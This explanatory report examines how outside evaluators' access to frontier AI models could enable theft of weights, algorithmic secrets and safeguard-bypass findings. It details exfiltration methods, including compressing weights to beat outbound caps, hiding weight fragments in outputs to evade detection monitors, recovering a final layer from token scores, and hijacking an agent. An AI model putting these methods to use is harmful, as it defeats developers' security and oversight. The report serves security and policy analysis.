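# Do outside evaluators make frontier AI models easier to steal?

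## What do outside evaluators do, and what could be stolen through them?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models. The company that trains a model, its developer, also controls who may use it and how. Developers test their own models at length, and many also let other organisations, called outside evaluators, test them, often before public release. Outside evaluators need some access to the model, and a thief or a foreign intelligence service could try to exploit that access.

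Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, describe four types of test. A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model could help someone cause large-scale harm, for instance by automating a cyberattack or helping to develop a biological weapon. A propensity test looks for unwanted tendencies such as deception. Safeguard testing means trying to get past the model's refusals and filters, and an uplift study measures how much the model would help a malicious person with a harmful task in real life. (Their study came out of workshops at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, with Google's support.)

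The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a paper from the developers' industry body, lists three reasons for developers to invite outside evaluators: outsiders can check the developer's own tests, try different methods that may find what the developer missed, and bring expertise the developer lacks. Outside expertise matters especially in classified subjects, where a company may lack both the data and the specialists.

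One example of outside evaluators' work is a November 2026 test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which builds simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, for models to attack. Its hardest range so far, Zero Energy, imitates a well-defended company network. Unlike earlier ranges, it has no weak path planted by the builders, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI spent five months on it. From 10 to 13 November, AISI ran a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on the range 12 times, and the model broke in every time, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage. One run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt.

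AISI ran the test with the model's cyber safeguards switched off. It had little choice, because testers can't tell whether a model is able to hack if it refuses to try. But for those four days, people outside OpenAI could use a model that was not yet available to the public and could break into a hardened network without human help.

### Who the evaluators are

Outside evaluators come in four kinds.

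- **Government institutes.** Besides AISI, which has tested frontier systems since November 2023, the main example is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that remained unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.
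- **Contractors.** Irregular, a company that specialises in cybersecurity evaluations, is one.
- **Nonprofits.** METR measures, among other things, how far an AI can carry out substantial tasks on its own.
- **Academic groups.** Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved outside researchers in February 2023.

In practice, different kinds of organizations work together. AISI built Zero Energy with SpecterOps, a security firm. The National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cybersecurity agency, reviewed the design. Neither job necessarily requires access to the model being tested. At CAISI, by contrast, staff from across the US government may take part in the evaluations themselves.

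### What a thief could want

The most valuable thing to steal is the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, point out that a thief can run the model or fine-tune it (train it further on data of the thief's choosing) without doing any research first. Hurel and colleagues name state-backed groups and commercial competitors as the main suspects. Either would need enough computing power to run a very large model, but both are likely to have it.

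Some thieves would settle for using the model. An unreleased model may be able to do things that no public one can, and a reduced-safeguard model, whose refusals or misuse filters have been weakened or removed, will help with requests that the public version refuses. Both appeal to criminals and state hacking groups. Evaluators are an obvious place to look for such models, since NIST confirms that developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. Evaluators themselves could also be malicious. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) raises the possibility of one using a "helpful-only" model, which hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests, for their own cyberattack.

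Algorithmic secrets are unpublished knowledge of how a developer built its model, such as the design of the network, the recipe for training it and the techniques that make it run efficiently. Experts told the RAND team that some of the most important ideas in the field could be shared in a casual conversation at a party. Improvements of this sort halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a nearly threefold gain each year (2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8). Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of training a model on human ratings of its answers, now a standard technique. A rival who had stolen that idea before publication would have gained no working model, but could have used it to improve every model it trained afterwards. These secrets are therefore most valuable to a competitor or a state that already has the computers,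 data and engineers to use them, though a thief without those could still sell them.

The fourth target is the evaluator's own output. A team that spends weeks attacking a model's safeguards ends up with a record of what worked, which would save time for anyone who wanted to misuse the public version. Charnock and colleagues include ways past the safeguards and weaknesses in the filters among the information that could help an adversary if leaked. Test transcripts may also contain hazardous material, such as details about particular pathogens. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents developers, also cautions that detailed documents about safeguards could help people exploit them. Unlike weights, a list of weak points loses much of its value once the developer has fixed them.

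### Stealing the weights and misusing the model

Public debate often calls the first two of these "model theft" without distinguishing them, and even specialists do something similar. Hurel and colleagues' "Model Theft" category covers both copying weights and distillation, in which a rival trains a new model on an existing model's answers without accessing its weights.

If someone steals a model's weights, the developer cannot take back the copy, see what the thief does with it or repair its safeguards. Unauthorised use usually means that someone has gained access to a tester's account, or that a tester is abusing one. In that case the model still runs on the developer's servers, so the developer can log requests, set limits and close the account.

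That assumes somebody notices the intrusion. Evaluators routinely ask models to break into networks or get round filters, so an intruder's requests could be hard to spot. If a model can get into a hardened test network in a little over five hours for about $50, even a stolen login that works only for a weekend might be enough for a serious attack. Stolen weights and misused accounts still call for different defences, because keeping the weights away from evaluators helps a great deal to prevent weight theft but does nothing to stop someone misusing an account.

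### Three levels of access

What a thief could steal through an evaluator depends on what the evaluator can access. Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each including everything in the one before. They did this partly because the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining it.

| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | What the developer discloses | Time for testing |
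|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Send queries, read the answers and the model's written-out reasoning; use helpful-only versions and versions from earlier in training; switch filters on and off | The standing instructions given to the model; topics excluded from its training data; how its safeguards work; brief assurances about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 (grey-box) | Fine-tune the model on the evaluator's own data; change how it picks its words; see the probabilities behind each word and the filters' responses | Settings for the model's tools and data connections; a detailed account of the developer's test methods | At least 20 business days |
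| AL3 (white-box) | See and change the model's internal states as it works; fine-tune it towards an objective of the evaluator's choosing; inspect the filters directly | A detailed breakdown of the training data and its preparation; full internal test reports and transcripts; the exact thresholds of the filters | More than 20 business days |

The argument for giving evaluators deeper access is that it allows better tests. An evaluator who can only send queries can test only a small fraction of the possible inputs, and may miss a dangerous ability that fine-tuning the model or inspecting its internals would reveal.

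Black-box access poses little risk to the weights but more to the other targets. Evaluators may get helpful-only models and disabled filters even at AL1, the lowest level, and these are what a criminal hacker wants. A test like Zero Energy needs no deeper access. At AL2, evaluators learn more about weak points, and the word probabilities can reveal facts about the model's size and design. The richest algorithmic secrets, such as how the developer selects and prepares its training data, become available at AL3.

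Definitions of AL3 differ on whether it includes the weights. Charnock and colleagues' list for that level covers the model's internal workings but does not mention a copy of the weights. Hurel and colleagues, who borrowed the three levels, add full access to the weights. The difference matters less than it seems, because an evaluator can examine the weights without holding a copy. The evaluator can work through an API, an interface that passes requests to the model and returns results, or at a machine on the developer's premises, and in either case the weights need not leave the developer's servers. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that outside evaluators had yet to try white-box access on any closed model, meaning one whose developer does not publish the weights.

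### Attack surface

A target's attack surface is all the people, machines and accounts through which an attacker could reach it. A developer already has a large one, which includes its employees, data centres and suppliers. An evaluator adds staff with logins, their work laptops and the servers where they store results. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues state that, as a general rule, an algorithmic secret is more likely to leak the more employees or contractors work with it. By that rule, every outside test raises the risk a little, and a test that involves several organisations raises it further.

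The rule doesn't show how much each addition matters. An evaluator adds theft risk only if it can reach something worth stealing and, as a rule of thumb, only if it is easier to attack than the developer. If an institute has only a query account, a spy who takes over its entire network will find no weights there. Thieves tend to take the easiest route, so an evaluator with better defences than the developer's is an unattractive target, though it still gives a patient thief another chance. RAND's scale of security levels, from SL1 to SL5, offers a common measure for comparing the two organisations' defences.

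An evaluator can make some things easier to steal without affecting others. For example, an institute may hold no model weights but keep, on an office laptop, a working list of ways past a model's filters.

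## What access do evaluators have today, and does anyone hold the weights?

Most outside evaluators use a model through an API, so the model stays on the developer's servers. Charnock and colleagues judged in January 2026 that black-box access was still the norm, although some evaluators had begun to see the model's written-out reasoning too. A few well-connected evaluators get considerably more access, mostly to unreleased models, confidential documents and the developer's internal systems rather than to the model's inner workings.

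### The government institutes

In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These build on earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. The agreements cover testing before and after release, other research and, where needed, work in classified environments. NIST does not say whether CAISI uses the models over an API or runs them on government machines, so its count of more than 40 completed evaluations gives little idea of how deep any of them went.

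The developers have been more forthcoming. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. This access helped CAISI's team understand how the system was built, and the team later attacked the released version. They found two previously unknown flaws and combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent. The attack worked about half the time and could have let an intruder take over the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

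From May 2025, the UK's AISI tried to get past the safeguards meant to stop people using OpenAI's models for biological weapons. OpenAI gave it helpful-only models, which don't refuse harmful requests, as well as prototypes of unreleased safeguards and the company's internal policy on biological misuse. AISI could also read the reasoning of the monitor models, separate AI systems that watch conversations for signs of misuse. On request, OpenAI switched off some of its protections and the system that bans suspicious accounts, so that AISI could attack one layer at a time without being banned. OpenAI points out that real attackers have none of these advantages.

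Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar help given to both institutes. They could test versions of Anthropic's models ranging from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded. Anthropic also gave them the design of its safeguards, a record of known weaknesses, and detailed rules on which requests its filters should block. The testers could see the filters' scores, which showed how close each attempt had come to succeeding.

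UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies shared non-public tools and details of their safeguards. Charnock and colleagues classify seeing a filter's responses as AL2, or grey-box, access. The institutes therefore had grey-box access to the safeguards and, on the published evidence, black-box access to the models behind them. Neither company lists fine-tuning, internal states or weights among the things it shared.

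Both companies also talked to the testers often. OpenAI's teams met AISI's about once a week, and Anthropic kept daily channels open with the institutes during critical phases and held frequent technical sessions with them. None of the access levels cover conversation, but if important algorithmic secrets can slip out in casual talk, as the experts in RAND's study believed, regular meetings between engineers are also a form of access.

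UK AISI's *Incident Report* on a test that went wrong in July 2026 calls AISI a "trusted testing partner" that can disable developers' cyber filters, which block help with hacking. AISI had made 122 runs with seven models, all in its own research environment.

The models need not have been on AISI's computers. An AI agent consists of a model and a program that gives the model its task, carries out its commands and sends back the results. AISI can run the program and the simulated network on its own computers while the model runs in the developer's data centre.

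AISI evidently tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra this way, through an API. The Stack quotes OpenAI's model card, the document a developer publishes alongside a new model, as saying that the user API did not reliably supply summaries of the model's reasoning during AISI's tests. On long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of the summaries were missing.

Even a trusted partner can't be sure of getting access to the next model. Anthropic reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI before the model's September 2026 launch, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

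### METR, Apollo Research and Irregular

METR publishes the most detailed accounts of the access it receives. For its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had API access to the final model, a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual safeguards) and the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI also supplied a guide to setting up its coding agent and answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published summary.

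An earlier exercise gave an outside evaluator deeper access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let the nonprofit query their most capable internal model or models and see the raw reasoning. They also shared confidential information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI inside the company, and how fast progress was going. During the exercise, a thief who broke into METR could have queried the strongest models of four competing companies without breaking into each one.

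METR has also reviewed a non-public, unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage (METR, 2026). In a separate review of Anthropic's claims about automated research, METR had some of the non-public evidence behind them, including internal test suites and a survey of how Anthropic's staff used its models.

METR's staff have worked on developers' internal systems too. METR's *Updates* record that one employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. In October 2026 METR reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI by one of its employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Charnock and colleagues' levels hardly cover this kind of access, because they mainly describe what an evaluator can do with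 a model. In these exercises the evaluators learned where the developers' own defences fail, which would be useful even to a thief with no login to any model.

What METR itself considers sensitive can be seen from a post on its security, in which METR (2026) sorts its data into four categories:

- published material;
- unpublished results from public models, and the keys (digital passwords for an API) that give access to those models;
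- output from private models, and keys to unreleased models, to models without their production safeguards or to hidden reasoning;
- highly sensitive business information, such as how a developer designs and trains its models, when it plans to release them and what has gone wrong internally.

None of the four includes weights. But METR ranks information about design and training above the keys to an unreleased model. An evaluator can learn algorithmic secrets from what the developer tells it, even without white-box access.

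The keys are still valuable. METR (2026) says that under its confidentiality rules, access to models stays inside private networks, and only researchers working on a given evaluation can query the model or read its answers. This, too, is access to a model on somebody else's servers.

METR also tests models without the developer's help. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists three such evaluations, all of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. The weights of these models are public, so evaluators can keep copies without making theft any easier. Every joint evaluation on the list is of an OpenAI or Anthropic model.

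Less is public about the access given to Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the contractor Irregular. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), an organisation that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI listed Apollo, METR and Pattern Labs (Irregular's former name) among its outside testers. It said outside assessors had received early checkpoints of its o3 model (copies saved partway through training) and the versions it was considering for release. OpenAI has since described Irregular as one of its external cybersecurity testing partners. None of this suggests more than black-box access, which on Charnock and colleagues' scale includes checkpoints.

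Many testers get less access. Researchers often share a single API connection with other testers and soon hit its usage limits, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, and some have days for work that used to get weeks. Charnock and colleagues found that Apollo and AISI each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. These limits make tests worse, but they also reduce the risk of theft. A usage cap would hinder a thief who had stolen an evaluator's login, particularly one who wanted the huge number of answers that distillation requires.

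### Has a developer ever handed over the weights?

As far as the published descriptions show, no developer in the arrangements above copied a closed model's weights to an evaluator's own machines. The closest case is at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory.

In January 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced an agreement with OpenAI to install one of the company's reasoning models on Venado, the laboratory's newest supercomputer. *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Keating, 2026) reports that an OpenAI representative arrived that May with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3, according to a passage van der Weij quotes on the forum LessWrong. By late August, Venado was running o3 on a classified network, and researchers from the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories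 shared the machine (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025).

OpenAI sent the o3 weights there for the laboratory's research, including work on how plutonium ages, and not for a safety evaluation. The laboratory had assessed the reasoning of an earlier OpenAI model, o1, before the installation. Even so, the case shows that a developer will put the weights of a leading closed model on another organisation's computers if the customer is important enough and the security satisfies both sides. The weights fitted into briefcases, but the machine that runs them has 2,560 specialised processors, so a small nonprofit could store a stolen or borrowed model far more easily than it could use one.

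The academics who received LLaMA from Meta in 2023 held a restricted model's weights on their own machines. But Meta was distributing it for research in general, and it was much smaller than the leading closed models at the time.

The lack of a public case is fairly good evidence that METR doesn't hold the weights of closed models. METR's list of the categories of data it has to protect doesn't mention weights, and those of an unreleased model would be the most valuable item on it. But METR calls the list simplified, so it may have left weights out. Charnock and colleagues found that white-box access to closed models remained untried, which also suggests that evaluators don't hold the weights, since anyone who did would have white-box access. But they drew mainly on published reports, so they too would have missed a secret arrangement.

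Evaluators' silence about holding weights is only weak evidence that they don't hold them, because many have promised confidentiality. METR warns its staff not to confirm that they lack access to something, since a series of denials would let a listener work out what they do have. A developer might also want to keep the location of a second copy of its weights secret.

The uncertainty is greatest for classified testing. Secure government networks are usually cut off from the internet, so testers inside one cannot call a developer's public API. The model would have to run on hardware connected to the classified network, and the government, the developer or a cloud company could own that hardware. OpenAI and Los Alamos had good reason to publicise their research partnership, and did, but an intelligence agency testing a model's ability to hack might have no reason to disclose its arrangement.

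The nonprofits and contractors probably hold no weights for closed frontier models. API access meets most of their current needs, and developers have little reason to take the extra risk of sharing weights. The government institutes probably hold none either, but this is less certain.

### What European law adds

In the arrangements described so far, the developer agreed to give access and could refuse next time. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that evaluators therefore have to stay on good terms with the companies. The European Union has taken two steps towards making access mandatory.

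The first is the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies may choose to sign. Signatories agree to give outside evaluators appropriate access to their models, information about them and enough time, which for most evaluations is normally at least 20 business days. The code recognises three standards of appropriate access: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "other more innovative processes". Charnock and colleagues interpret these as AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively. If they are right, a company could often meet the code with black-box access, and none of the three standards would require it to give anyone a copy of the weights.

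The second is the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Article 92 lets the European Commission, whose AI Office supervises general-purpose models, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The Commission can do this when a company's documents are not enough to determine whether it is following the law, or to investigate Europe-wide risks. It can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the Commission's power to impose these fines.

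Article 92 does not mention weights, although "other technical means" could perhaps include inspecting them on the developer's premises. Who chooses the evaluator matters more for the risk of theft. A developer that doubts an evaluator's security can now share less with it, or nothing. If the Commission uses Article 92, the developer will have to give access to evaluators it did not choose and rely on the Commission to have checked their security. The developer may already know some of them, since METR already gives the AI Office technical assistance.

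The table shows the deepest access on record for each evaluator, with Los Alamos for comparison. "Probably" marks an inference from how the evaluator or developer describes the work.

| Evaluator | Deepest documented access | Whose machines run the model |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Unprotected models, filter scores and safeguard documents from Anthropic; early access to ChatGPT Agent | Probably the developer's; unknown for classified tests |
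| UK AISI | The same from Anthropic; helpful-only models, safeguard prototypes and monitor reasoning from OpenAI; cyber filters off | OpenAI's for GPT-6 Astra, over an API; probably the developer's for other models |
| METR | Strongest internal models of four developers, with raw reasoning; unredacted reports; three-week exercises on internal monitoring systems | The developer's, over an API |
| Apollo Research | Early checkpoints and release candidates of o3 | Probably the developer's |
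| Irregular | Early checkpoints and release candidates of o3 | Probably the developer's |
| Los Alamos (research use) | The weights of o3 | The laboratory's own, on a classified network |

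## How could an evaluator's access lead to theft?

A thief could steal the whole model from an evaluator that keeps a copy of the weights, though hardly any evaluator does, as far as the public record shows. Thieves can also use an evaluator's logins, the answers it collects and the documents it receives, and each gives them something different.

### RUSI's Access–Risk Matrix

The Access–Risk Matrix, which Hurel and colleagues published for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in May 2026, is the most detailed public attempt to link kinds of access to kinds of theft. They developed it in three online workshops between October and December 2025 and drew on 39 experts, some from frontier developers. Google supported the project and has an interest in how much access outsiders get.

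Four of the risks in the matrix bear directly on theft:

- **Model theft:** getting a working copy of the model, by copying the weights or by distillation.
- **Capability reconstruction:** learning enough about how the developer trained a model to build a similar one.
- **Credential compromise:** using a login or key that belongs to an evaluator.
- **Access persistence:** exploiting access that stays open after the agreed period.

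A "high" rating means the attack would be much harder without this kind of access. "Medium" means the access helps considerably but is not the main means of attack, and "low" means it contributes little or indirectly.

| Kind of access | Model theft | Capability reconstruction | Credential compromise | Access persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and answers | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
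| Reading the model's internals | High | Medium | Medium | Not rated |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | Not rated | Medium | High |
| Settings | Not rated | Not rated | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | Not rated | High | Medium | Not rated |
| Test data and results | Not rated | Medium | Medium | Not rated |
| Tools and outside connections | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated | High |
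| Servers that run the model | Medium | Low | High | High |

The ratings are expert judgement. Hurel and colleagues call them indicative and ask for real-world data to check them against. The ratings also have some minor flaws. For example, the study counts API credentials as part of "tools and outside connections", but the matrix gives that row no rating for credential compromise. Nor do the ratings measure how often thieves try.

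The study covers access by evaluation companies and independent researchers. It excludes government regulators and law enforcement, and therefore apparently CAISI and the UK's AISI, although both have had unusually deep access to developers' safeguards. Despite the risks they list, Hurel and colleagues recommend that security concerns not hinder safety-critical testing.

The row for "reading the model's internals" covers both evaluators that hold the weights and evaluators that inspect them on the developer's servers. Stealing the weights is much harder in the second case.

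### A copy on the evaluator's machines

Someone who steals the weights from an evaluator gets everything they would have gotten by stealing them from the developer. This can happen only if the evaluator has white-box access (AL3) and the developer has also handed over the weights file. The closest public case to such a handover is still Los Alamos, which received o3 for research.

Once the weights are on the evaluator's machines, the developer's defences no longer protect them. An attacker can break in over the evaluator's network, or an employee can carry the weights out on a portable drive. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) rate threats to remote testing by the resources an attacker needs and by how far the threat depends on malicious intent. A state that infiltrates an evaluator's systems to steal weights ranks highest on both. Few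 attackers could do this, but those who could also have the computers to run the stolen model.

The surest way to protect a model's weights is not to give the evaluator a copy. If the developer does share them, the evaluator needs defences as good as the developer's, including guarded rooms, screened staff and machines with no internet connection.

A watermark can help trace a stolen model. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, tested marks hidden in the model's weights and found that they were reasonably robust and required few resources. A developer could presumably give each recipient a differently marked copy to find out whose copy had leaked.

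### Reading the weights on the developer's machines

Evaluators can also study the weights without having a copy of them, which Tlaie and Farrell call "de facto white-box" access. For example, a researcher might look for the parts of the network that become active when the model deceives someone, and take away a table of results.

A thief who hijacked such a session would already be inside some of the developer's defences, but would still have to get the weights out. Their size makes that slow. A model with a trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes. If the developer lets no more than 10 gigabytes a day leave its servers, copying the model takes 100 days:

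1,000 GB ÷ 10 GB per day = 100 days

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends outbound caps of this kind and reports that Anthropic uses them. A cap slows the copying, which gives the developer more time to notice the theft. Brown and colleagues assume that the developer has the same chance, p, of detecting the thief each day. If copying takes T days, the thief finishes unnoticed with probability (1 − p)^T. For example, if the daily chance of detection were 1%, a thief who needed 100 days would succeed about 37% of the time.

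A thief can shorten the wait by compressing the model. Companies that compress their own models need the result to run well immediately, but a thief can accept a badly damaged copy and repair it later with more training. Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 1.15 bits per parameter, then retrained it on a billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), compared with seven trillion in its original training. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by only 1.6%.

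At 1.15 bits per parameter, the trillion-parameter model would take up about 144 gigabytes. The thief would need about two weeks instead of 100 days, and at the same 1% daily risk would succeed about 87% of the time.

Some evidence suggests that a frontier model would survive such compression better than a small one, though it might do worse. When Brown and colleagues compressed a 70-billion-parameter model to 0.1 bits per parameter, the weights they recovered were still very close to the originals. But that test measured only how close the weights were, not how well the recovered model worked.

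A developer can respond by lowering the cap, as long as it leaves room for customers' answers. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) reduced a model's answers to about 3% of their original size by having the model restate them briefly and then compressing the text. If the 10 gigabytes a day were all plain text, the same method would reduce them to about 300 megabytes. With a cap at that level, even the compressed weights would take about 16 months to copy.

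But caps can interfere with deep testing. Suppose a model has 100 layers, each producing 10,000 numbers per token, and each number takes two bytes to store. Saving all of them takes two megabytes per token, so an evaluator would use up a 10-gigabyte allowance after 5,000 tokens, about the length of a long article. The evaluator could avoid this by doing the analysis on the developer's machines and taking away only the results.

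An evaluator cannot do any of this copying through an ordinary API account. The server returns text that it computes from the weights, and it will not return the weight file however many queries the evaluator sends.

The one exception is an attacker who has also broken into the server. They could hide fragments of the weights in the model's answers and collect them through an account, perhaps an evaluator's. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) describes a way to catch this by checking the server's responses. Some attacks that hid only a few hundredths of a bit in each token still escaped detection over 250 responses. At 0.03 bits per token, a thief would need about 270 trillion tokens to extract a terabyte of weights, so the check makes this route nearly useless for stealing them. The check protects small secrets less well, because a 256-bit encryption key would fit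 in about 8,500 tokens at the same rate.

### Stolen logins and keys

A login or API key is much easier to steal than a terabyte of weights. Someone who steals one can do whatever the evaluator could, at any access level. With many of the accounts described above, that means using an unreleased model or one without its safeguards.

Stealing a model through an evaluator's access may take no skill. In one of Tlaie and Farrell's examples, someone accidentally posts an API key publicly. This example is at the bottom of both their scales because anyone who finds the key can use it. Slightly more capable attackers send evaluators fake messages to trick them into giving up their passwords. In other cases, an evaluator stores its credentials carelessly.

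Stolen API keys are already useful to attackers. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes a politically motivated hacker who used them in a campaign against several victims. A year earlier, according to the report, campaigns like this would have needed many skilled people.

According to Hurel and colleagues, stolen credentials make every other kind of theft easier. An intruder who starts with an account that has few permissions may be able to use it to reach one that has more. This is partly why they rate the risk as medium even for kinds of access that seem harmless, such as seeing a model's settings.

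The usual defences against stolen passwords work here too. A hardware security key, a small device the user needs to log in, makes a stolen password useless on its own. API keys are harder to protect because programs use them with nobody there to confirm each request. A developer can limit the damage from a stolen key by making it work only from the evaluator's own network and only for the model being tested, and by cancelling it quickly if something looks wrong. Hurel and colleagues also want developers to assess an evaluator's security before giving it access, and to require it by contract to report any breach.

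### Distillation through queries

Distillation, or training a new model on an existing model's answers, requires only black-box access (AL1), so anyone with a working account can try it. The new model gains some of the original's abilities, but Brown and colleagues note that distilled models in earlier research typically performed much worse than the originals.

American developers and the US government say that companies have nevertheless put great effort into distilling models. In January 2025, OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have distilled its models through mass automated queries. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

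Anthropic later attributed a much larger campaign to Alibaba, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million requests a day, or roughly 850 per account.

In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six China-based companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens from American models (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). The agencies say that the Chinese government probably knew, and that distillation was the core of how these companies developed their own models. Moonshot allegedly took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.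 At the end of that month OpenAI also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

The accusations come from the Chinese companies' competitors and from a rival government, and not everyone accepts them. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article in China's state-run Global Times, Chen and Zhang (2026) quote Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian says that the whole industry uses distillation and that the accusations are meant to hold back China's progress.

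Developers can count requests to their own servers, so the volume figures are fairly good evidence that somebody collected answers on a huge scale. They don't show how much those answers contributed to the resulting models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that neither the agencies nor Anthropic measured how important distillation is to China's AI sector as a whole.

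None of these reports describes a company distilling a model through an evaluator. The companies had little need to, because they reached the models through fraudulent accounts, shared subscriptions, cloud providers and a grey market of go-betweens who hide where requests come from. Once a model is on sale to the public, evaluators add very little to the risk of distillation.

Before a model's release, an evaluator's account may be the only way for an outsider to query it. The account may also show raw reasoning, which METR received from four developers. The three agencies list extracting reasoning among the more advanced distillation tactics, but a thief with METR's access could read it directly. Answers from a helpful-only model could also teach the copy to help with requests that the public version refuses.

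A thief would still have trouble collecting enough exchanges. Collecting sixteen million during a test of 20 working days would require 800,000 a day from a single organisation. A usage limit could prevent that, though nobody has published how many exchanges with raw reasoning a rival would need.

The agencies recommend some defences that suit ordinary customers better than evaluators. They advise developers to watch for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, but an evaluator with a few days to test a model may well behave like that. They also suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. If a developer did this to an evaluator by mistake, the evaluator would be testing a worse model than the real one and might miss a dangerous ability. OpenAI exempted AISI from its automatic bans so that AISI could finish its tests.

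Developers can instead register an evaluator's accounts, agree in advance how much it will use them and investigate if it goes over.

Distillers can also get a model's answers from someone who has already collected them. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reports that companies may be able to stop direct attacks fairly easily, but that buying other people's conversations with a model is harder to prevent. Evaluators keep large numbers of such conversations. A thief who copied their stored transcripts would send no queries for the developer to detect. Hurel and colleagues therefore want evaluators to have rules for storing and deleting transcripts, and contracts that forbid them to log data in a way that would support distillation.

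### Recovering part of a model from its answers

Querying a model can sometimes reveal a small part of its weights. Brown and colleagues recount that in 2016 Tramèr and colleagues recovered the exact weights of a logistic classifier, which is far simpler than a language model, just by querying it. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used the same approach to recover the exact final layer of a language model, as they report in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*.

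The final layer turns a list of perhaps several thousand internal numbers into a score for each token in the model's vocabulary, which may contain 100,000 tokens. Because relatively few numbers determine so many scores, the scores are not independent. Someone who sees enough of them can work out the length of the list and then the layer's weights.

The final layer is a small part of a model. If the internal list had 10,000 entries, the layer would contain a billion parameters, a thousandth of a trillion-parameter model. A thief could not run the layer without the rest of the model. But the length of the list is a detail of the model's design that a developer may prefer to keep secret.

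The attack depends on the scores, or on probabilities calculated from them. Hurel and colleagues count access to the scores as AL2. A developer can make the attack much harder by giving evaluators only the finished text, or scores for only a few tokens at a time. But the probabilities show how close a model came to giving a dangerous answer, and evaluators would lose some of that information.

### Leaked documents

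A rival may not need the model itself if it can learn how the developer made it. Hurel and colleagues rate training data as a high risk for reconstructing a model's capabilities because the data and the methods for preparing it together amount to a blueprint. They rate test results as a medium risk because the results show what the model can do and where its development is heading.

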